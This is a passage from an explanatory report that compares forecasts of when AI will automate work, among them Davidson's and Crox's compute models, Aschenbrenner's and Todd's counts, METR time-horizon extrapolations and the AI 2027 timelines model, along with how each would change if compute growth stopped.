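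Together, the two changes moved the forecast about 12 years earlier, to late 2028. This is less than the sum of their separate effects, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed. Crox then worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet, which put full automation in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. Their average is close to 2030, the date in Crox's summary. The AI Futures Project describes the updated model as giving the late 2020s or early 2030s, which fits all the combined results except the 2026 and 2035 scenarios.

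| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson, best guess | 2044 |
| Davidson, best guess with longer thinking | about 2040 |
| Davidson, median of 10,000 runs | 2043 |
| Crox, new growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Crox, new requirement only | 2032 |
| Crox, both changes | late 2028 |
| Crox, average of three scenarios | about 2030 |

AI had not automated all tasks by early December 2026, so the most aggressive scenario has almost certainly failed. Crox's updated version of the model also projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and Grok 4 used about 24 times as much. Compute has therefore not fallen behind the projection, as it would have if the new growth rates had been too high.

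The estimate of 2.5% is much less secure, and Crox acknowledged that it was hard to ground in data. A wider gap now delays full automation, because Crox fixed what AI could already do. In Davidson's model, which fixed the requirement for full automation, a wider gap instead brought useful AI forward. In Crox's slowest scenario, a gap of eight orders of magnitude raises the requirement for full automation to 10^35 FLOP.

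Automation feedback affects the date of full automation much less in the updated model than in the original. Crox estimates that AI's help with research brings the date forward by only one or two years, because the inputs are already growing so fast. Dividing 5.3 orders of magnitude by 1.08 a year gives nearly the same date, just under five years from the end of 2024. The feedback matters mostly afterwards. In the updated model, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. This is probably too high, because the program seems to retrain its largest model continuously and without delay, whereas developers need months for each run.

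### GATE

Davidson had to guess when investors would respond to AI and how much they would then spend, and he listed this as a weakness. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment by combining a compute-based model of AI development with a model of economic growth. People in the model invest more when they expect AI to pay off, and expanding quickly costs them extra. Spending rises as automation becomes more valuable, so *GATE* doesn't need to assume a date when investors respond.

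According to the AI Futures Project, GATE gives a date of 2034 for AGI with the median inputs. Crox's first step also gave 2034, but GATE's result does not confirm that date because the step still relied on Davidson's requirement of 10^36 FLOP.

### If physical compute stopped growing

Davidson's model and GATE both multiply software efficiency by training compute. If developers could never train with more physical compute than they have now, only better software could increase the result.

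If training compute stopped growing, Davidson's original model would put AGI about 95 years away. The largest training run he mentioned used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below his requirement, and software that doubles in efficiency every 2.5 years gains 0.12 orders a year. AI would not speed up progress for a long time, because the model requires about 4 × 10^30 FLOP before AI can do even 5% of tasks in the economy, and software alone would take 50 years to close that gap. Feedback from automation brought the forecast forward only if compute kept growing first.

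Crox's version depends less on compute. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10^27 FLOP, and software has improved roughly a hundredfold since 2022 if it has kept tripling every year. That makes about 10^29 effective FLOP, or 3.3 orders of magnitude below Crox's requirement. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, closing this gap would take about three years. If compute stopped growing but software kept improving 3× a year, it would take about seven.

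Software would probably not keep improving 3× a year. To reproduce that pace, Crox had to let the number of researchers and the compute they use for experiments both grow 2.4× a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If both stopped growing, researchers would do the same amount of work each year, but each year's work would add proportionally less to the total. Software would then improve about 17-fold over the next ten years, instead of about 59,000-fold.

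The actual delay would depend on how well people and AI can do research without more compute for experiments. In Davidson's model, extra researchers achieve less when compute for experiments is scarce. The reviewer thought this limit might be mild, because researchers can often test a new design with a tiny fraction of the compute of a full training run. Davidson gave about a 65% chance that AGI, once it existed, would improve software at an accelerating rate for a while on roughly fixed hardware. The research group Forethought later also found such an acceleration likely, but considered the fixed supply of compute a major obstacle.

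The reviewer also doubted that gains from software and compute simply multiply. Transformers outperform an older type of network by a margin that grows with scale. In the data the reviewer used, scaling from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would make the advantage about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier implies. If other software advances work the same way, freezing compute would also make each later one less valuable.

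## Adding up several drivers: Aschenbrenner (2024) and Todd (2025)

Davidson used a computer program to model how his drivers affected one another, while two widely read forecasts used arithmetic that a reader can redo on paper. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, added up orders of magnitude and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote its *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. The first version gave roughly even odds of AI with transformative effects by around 2030. Both men named several drivers, so neither date seems to depend on a single trend.

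### Aschenbrenner's count

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, started from the four years between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. Training GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as training GPT-2, an increase of about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He estimated that better algorithms added another one to two orders, so effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders.

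Aschenbrenner expected compute and algorithmic efficiency each to keep growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. By the end of 2027, he thought compute would very likely grow by two orders and could plausibly grow by three, and his best guess for algorithms was two. That gave a total of three to six orders, with a best guess of five. An increase of that size had already taken models from a preschooler's ability to a high-school student's, so he argued that another could produce a system able to do an AI researcher's work, which was how he defined AGI.

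If each of the two drivers adds half an order of magnitude a year, they add only four orders of magnitude in four years. Reaching the fifth would take something extra, such as the cluster costing over $100 billion that Aschenbrenner considered plausible but less certain.

Cotra and Davidson had each estimated a compute requirement, whereas Aschenbrenner used the comparison with schoolchildren. Nobody knows whether an AI researcher is as far from a high-school student as the student is from a preschooler. If the distance from student to researcher is seven orders of magnitude rather than five, his date falls two years later at the pace he assumes.

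Aschenbrenner's third driver is "unhobbling," his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as reasoning step by step or working with tools. He cited an Epoch AI survey in which techniques of this kind often gave the same improvement as 5 to 30 times more training compute. He did not put a number on this driver and left its gains out of the five orders of magnitude, but he expected them to turn a chatbot into an agent that works like a remote colleague.

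Part of that change also takes compute. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which Aschenbrenner equated with a few minutes of human thought. He hoped models would reach millions of tokens, or several months. In an experiment he cited on the board game Hex, using 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play made up for using one order of magnitude less in training. He estimated that, at a similar ratio, four more orders of magnitude of compute for thinking would improve a model about as much as three more for training.

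Aschenbrenner was right that models would soon be able to think for longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after he published his forecast. He had in mind models that would think for millions of tokens, but in September 2026 OpenAI models used more than 100 billion tokens to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

### The predicted clusters

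Aschenbrenner also predicted that the largest training clusters, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, would grow tenfold every two years.

| Year | Predicted chips | Predicted power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | GPT-4's cluster, his starting point |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | about 100,000 chips and 150 MW by early 2025 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | 1.5 million at the largest known site |
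| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | 3.7 million planned by January 2028 |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | not yet known |

The 2024 prediction was right to within a few months, and the 2026 prediction was slightly too low. According to Epoch AI, the largest site is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, and the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power.

But Aschenbrenner was predicting training clusters, and companies also use their sites to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 or more Blackwell chips, each equivalent to roughly two H100s, so the run used the equivalent of 200,000 H100s or more, perhaps a fifth of the predicted million. Training compute is a better test of his predicted growth rate. Astra used nearly 50 times as much as GPT-4, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude in three and a half years, which is almost exactly the half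 an order of magnitude a year he predicted.

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a site with 10 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2028 looks too high. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site is growing about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.2× in his table. At 2.2×, the largest site would reach about 8 million by the end of 2028 and 10 million the following spring. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a company that wants 10 million by the end of 2028 would have to start about now. During 2030 the largest site would grow from about 17 million to 38 million, well short of the 100 million he predicts.

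The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing 2.5× a year, also according to Epoch AI, so a single cluster can grow 3.2× a year only by using a larger share of those chips each year.

### Todd's four drivers

Todd attributed recent progress to larger pretraining runs, reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, and better agent software. In reinforcement learning, developers give a model problems with checkable answers and adjust it towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. Agent software, or scaffolding, gives a model memory and tools so it can plan and carry out long tasks.

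For pretraining, Todd multiplied 4× a year from compute by 3× from algorithms. Growth of 12× a year would allow a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute by around 2028, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reinforcement learning had even more room to grow, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning compute for its R1 model, and larger companies could afford a thousand times more. Todd also expected models to think up to 100,000 times longer about valuable problems.

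He had the least evidence about agents, but expected small gains in reliability to matter a great deal. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task about one time in ten, but at 99% it finishes about four times in five.

Both forecasters put much of their probability of AGI before the early 2030s because they expected progress to slow after that. Aschenbrenner argued that people should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute, not over years. If AGI is equally likely to need any of the next ten orders, a year in which developers cross one order has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, and a year in which they cross 0.3 has a 3% chance. He expected about ten orders in the 2020s and much slower growth after the early 2030s, when companies could no longer multiply their budgets or draw in many more researchers. Todd likewise expected either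 AGI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown.

On this reasoning, the most likely date for AGI depends on when spending grows fastest. If the spending boom ended early, the probability would move to later decades, even though AGI would be no harder to build.

### The October 2026 scoring

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's predictions with the results. Many of the predictions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that he joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

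| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
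| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like a Millennium Prize one | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. The median date in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers was 2054, which was 28 years too late. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

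Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, though not by much. Todd thinks that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts.

His two clear misses were on mathematics and programming, where progress was faster than he predicted, although his estimates had been higher than most. He predicted a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and says that is on track. The updated 80,000 Hours essay puts the September figure at three hours. Doubling every four months from there gives about five hours by the end of December, the bottom of his range. His prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of the year may also have been too optimistic.

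Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster one continued. Second, he had misread how scores grow. When a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 10% to 20% takes no longer than going from 2% to 4%.

He thinks the world has moved 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress on their scenario's quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace in February and about 75% by July.

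The largest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. The scoring is therefore good evidence that people underestimated progress on well-defined problems, but much weaker evidence about AGI, which must also handle long, messy work that nobody can grade automatically.

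### One supply of chips

Three of Todd's four drivers use compute directly. A chip used for pretraining cannot run reinforcement learning or process a customer's question at the same time, so a chip shortage would slow all three. Agent software needs less compute, but developers now improve agents partly through reinforcement learning in simulated environments, which also uses chips.

Developers have already had to choose between these uses. Todd reports that growth in pretraining has slowed somewhat because companies found better uses for their chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he notes that the price of compute rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of falling about 30% annually.

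Part of the recent rapid progress also came from a one-off gain. Reinforcement learning has grown from at most about 1% of training compute to more than half. That shift alone multiplied its compute by at least about fifty, on top of any growth in the total. Similar catching up made OpenAI's 2018 trend so steep. From now on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

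Algorithmic progress also depends on hardware, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that AI tools had made researchers at Anthropic about 1.6 times as productive by early 2026. Todd, who reports the estimate, thinks such a gain would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Aschenbrenner expected that even millions of automated researchers would speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold, because they would share a limited supply of chips for experiments.

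Investment also links the drivers. If algorithms stopped improving, each new model would be less impressive, and investors would have less reason to pay for a larger cluster. Adding the drivers together gives the right total while they all grow, but it understates the chance that they all slow down at once.

### If compute stopped growing

Two of the five orders of magnitude Aschenbrenner projected were to come from algorithms, so he would still have had about 40% of his total if compute had stayed at GPT-4's level. Freezing compute today would have a smaller effect, because Astra has already added 1.7 orders of compute since GPT-4, and algorithms have added about as much if they kept to his rate. The remaining 1.6 orders would take until early 2028 if both kept growing at his pace, and until late 2029 with algorithms alone.

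For Todd's forecast, growth in effective compute would fall from 12× to 3× a year, which is about 44% of the earlier rate in orders of magnitude. Two years of progress at the old pace would take four and a half, so the four years to the end of 2030 would bring less than two years' worth of that progress. Reinforcement learning could at most double its share of training compute. Models could still think for longer as they became cheaper to run. Aschenbrenner estimated that the cost of scoring about 50% on a set of competition mathematics problems fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. Prices also reflect better chips and profit margins, so software accounts for only part of that fall.

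These figures assume that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate, which is unlikely. Todd estimates that if compute grew only 50% a year, two years of progress would take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also grew much more slowly. Freezing both would slow progress further. In Davidson's model of software research, with Crox's growth rates, the 1.6 orders of magnitude left in Aschenbrenner's count would take about 19 years if the number of researchers and their experiment compute both stopped growing and AI gave them no extra help. Aschenbrenner's second jump would then arrive in the mid-2040s instead of 2028.

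## Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Aschenbrenner and Todd added up the inputs to AI and then had to judge how capable the resulting systems would be. METR's time horizons measure ability directly, so anyone can extend the trend to a month or a year of work without mentioning compute. But compute also grew exponentially over the years the trend covers, so a forecast that extends the trend may rest on the unstated assumption that compute will keep growing.

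### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do its tasks. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean time of their successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve gives a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

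The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents usually work several times faster. It also averages over very uneven results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

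METR chooses self-contained tasks that a newcomer could do and a computer can score, so they are cleaner than most paid work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed greatly.

METR introduced the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. A doubling time of 196 days, the more exact figure, means growth of about 3.6× a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models when METR announced the result in March 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. A month of work is about 170 hours, or seven and a half doublings more, so extrapolating the trend gave a one-month horizon in early 2029.

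*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a later analysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how far the measurements support this kind of extrapolation. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times always changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every seven months, that shift would move a forecast date by about eight months.

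Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in 2025, so some of the rapid growth between them came from crossing the range where difficulty barely rises.

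### A model with compute underneath

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, written as training compute C times the algorithmic gain A:

Y = F(A × C)

They assume very little about the function F. Algorithms improve through experiments, and the pace depends on experiment compute E:

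dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β sets how quickly proportional gains become harder to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the proportional growth rate of algorithms, E^λ ÷ A^β. If E grows steadily, this rate settles once A^β grows as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then improve at λ/β times the proportional growth rate of experiment compute. Compute has been growing so quickly that the algorithmic growth rate gets halfway to this level within months.

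Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute. The main equation follows:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of (C + E)

Each growth rate is logarithmic. The symbol γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. In the bracket, the 1 represents compute spent on training, and λ/β represents compute spent on experiments that improve algorithms.

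From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires a constant γ, which makes the horizon's growth rate a fixed multiple of compute's. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which makes the multiple about 0.89. Compute growth of 4× a year would then make the horizon grow about 3.4× a year, close to the 3.6× that METR measured.

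### The check on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms and differ only in training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families each contain several such models. Whitfill and colleagues ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. They fitted one slope to all 30 points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained most of the variation that remained after accounting for the intercepts, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

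The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3 on the same text, while developers usually train larger models on more. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949 but did not remove all of the curvature. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the evidence decisive because it came from only two model families.

The check also cannot support the model's boldest claim, which is about why algorithms improve. Comparing AI models with identical algorithms shows only how training compute affects the horizon. A model in which clever researchers mattered more than experiments would predict the same straight lines.

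The fitted slope gives a new estimate of algorithmic progress, because the horizon growth that training compute doesn't explain is attributed to algorithms. The estimate is about 3.5× a year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for text prediction, but its 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×.

### A slowdown around 2028

To turn the equation into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which spending grows at roughly the historical pace until about 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that after 2030 spending would keep growing at the projected 2029–2030 rate, and that FLOP per dollar would keep increasing at its 2018–2025 rate.

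With the slowdown, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches them seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always shorter, so it has further to grow when the slowdown begins. Week-long tasks at 50% success are delayed by about two years, or by seven if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real.

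These delays depend on the assumption that research labour, whether human or AI, never limits algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They argue that it keeps the equation simple and is plausible if experiments are the main bottleneck.

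They also tested a version in which labour has a two-thirds weight in algorithmic progress and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, because human staff grow much more slowly than compute. If AI multiplied research labour tenfold every year, horizons in this version would grow about 1.5 times as fast with compute growing 4× a year, and halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by little more than a quarter.

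### Faster growth in 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours (METR, 2026). The trend in time horizons since 2019 stayed the same, but the recent trend became steeper.

| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year, 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
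| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

Part of the change came from the new tasks. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper even though the models had not changed. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

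The new test also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, predicted in January that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, so the test could barely distinguish it from a stronger model. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

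Cotra also doubted that hours of human work would remain a meaningful measure for longer tasks. Ten people can't split the debugging of one program, but a project that takes one person several months usually breaks into pieces that take a few weeks each. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might then make progress on projects of any size. If so, a forecaster who requires a one-year time horizon has set the threshold too high.

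METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives results from a longer and more varied set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Earlier measurements agree with that rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, and reaching 40 hours by Astra's release ten months later takes just under three doublings. Horizons at 80% success are far shorter, about three hours in September according to 80,000 Hours.

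Progress has sped up on other measures too. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index on which the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curves best predicted later results on four measures and found clear acceleration on three: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. The exception was WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write a machine-learning program without outside tools.

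Progress has also been uneven within METR's own results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI does on the companies' own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

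A constant 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or only about 18 months at the latest pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, a date taken from METR's line will be more than 18 months too early for real research work.

### Does the acceleration count against compute?

Taken literally, the main equation of Whitfill and colleagues implies that compute growth has also accelerated. With their multiple of 0.89, research compute must grow nearly 14× a year for the horizon to grow 10×. But according to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models is still growing 5× a year, and growth in the computing power of AI chips sold has slowed from about 6× in 2023 to 2.5×. OpenAI's research compute grew less than 3× from 2024 to 2025, even after allowing for better chips.

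The same mismatch appears between individual models. Astra used about twice as much training compute as Grok 4, which was released 14 months earlier, but METR estimated Grok 4's time horizon at under two hours and Astra's at about a working week. The comparison is rough because the models come from different companies and METR tested them on different tasks. Still, a twofold rise in training compute cannot by itself explain a roughly twentyfold rise in the time horizon.

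One explanation for the acceleration is that developers changed how they used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues treat training compute as a single quantity and leave out the compute a model uses to work on its answer. Epoch AI found that the acceleration began when developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer thinking, but could not separate their effects. This change would also explain why progress was fastest in fields where answers can be checked, such as programming and mathematics.

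Reinforcement learning can now at most double its share of training compute, so the gain from shifting compute to it must soon end. If that shift caused the acceleration, the time horizon should return to roughly its old rate of growth and depend on total compute as it did before.

The size of the acceleration suggests that the shift explains only part of it. Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 196 days for the two years after the first reasoning models would make the horizon about eight times as long. With γ at 0.454, that eightfold gain is equivalent to about 90 times as much effective compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods saved developers nine-tenths of their pretraining, which accounts for a factor of ten, or about half of the gain in orders of magnitude. Longer thinking and further growth in reinforcement learning may account for some of the rest.

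The timing also fits this explanation poorly. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected much of the benefit to have arrived already. He had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours (Greenblatt 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than before but with no large jump. More than a year later, METR found no slowdown.

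The other main explanation contradicts the assumption about labour. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the difference.

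Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to help to double the pace of overall progress. If training compute grows no faster, algorithms must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour (the square of 2 to 3). Good ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra settled on about 10 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

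The public evidence for this explanation is thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. Mowshowitz, who accepts the conclusion, concedes that results from the public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Reports from staff are a weak check on Cotra's figure because people easily overestimate how much a tool speeds them up.

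Even if AI labour has become important, the trend still depends on hardware. AI systems that do research run on chips, and in Cotra's calculation, experiment compute still accounts for half of algorithmic progress. The acceleration is strong evidence against a fixed ratio between horizon growth and compute growth, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if compute growth slowed, because developers' total compute has kept growing throughout.

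### If compute stopped growing

A one-month horizon is just over two doublings beyond Astra's horizon of one working week. At the latest pace, AI would reach it around spring 2027, two years earlier than under the original trend and six years earlier than under the slowdown forecast.

Suppose instead that training and experiment compute stopped growing now, but algorithms kept improving 3.5× a year. With γ at 0.454, the horizon would double about every 15 months and reach one month in spring 2029. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of horizon growth and compute for the rest. On that estimate, the original 196-day doubling time would lengthen to about 14 months without compute growth.

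In Whitfill and colleagues' model, however, algorithms would not keep improving at that pace, because researchers would run the same number of experiments each year while further gains got harder to find. If doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of research (λ = 1), reaching a one-month time horizon would take about 20 years.

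## The AI 2027 forecast and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project also began by extending METR's time horizons, then replaced that single line with a model of several inputs. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI takes over all coding at a leading company and then reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best people, during 2027. The team chose that year because they considered it the most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. His co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

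### The curve behind the early dates

The team's timelines model predicted when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. In one of its two methods, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and doubled it every 4.5 months until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland put the required horizon at ten years, and Jurkovic put it at six weeks. The model then moved the date earlier because AI would increasingly help with research. The other method started from the date when AI would master a set of AI research tasks, and added the time needed to get from there to real projects.

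The first method gave a little under half its weight to steady doubling and about the same to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the faster curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1 months

This total never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The table shows how long the two curves take to reach each forecaster's requirement, counting 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out AI's help with research.

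| Required horizon | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80. That difference moves the date by 28 months if the doubling time stays constant, but by only eight months on the faster curve.

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model that focused mainly on this curve. The starting point barely affects the date. If AI could do only tasks lasting 15 nanoseconds, the faster curve would reach ten-year tasks just eight months later than it does from 15 minutes. When another reader entered 15 nanoseconds in the team's program, the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. The critic also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as exact, though it was one of the most important numbers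 in the model, and that many other accelerating curves fit METR's data as well. Long tasks might also be harder for AI than the curve assumed, because there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short jobs.

The team replied that it should have given the faster curve more weight. It argued that an AI that outperforms people at every task length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the trend must eventually bend upwards. It also argued that long tasks draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can manage a very long project can probably manage one twice as long. These are good reasons to expect a bend at some point, but they do not show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before. The early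 dates depended on both assumptions.

The critic had also found a programming error in how the model estimated AI's help with research, and correcting it moved the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder back by about nine months. After the team addressed the problems found by this critic and another, and made some smaller changes of its own, Lifland's median under the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

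The scenario's compute forecast has been more accurate. It assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about 2.25× a year, or roughly tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Epoch AI's figures for chip sales imply growth of 2.5× a year, which would produce the tenfold increase about three months early.

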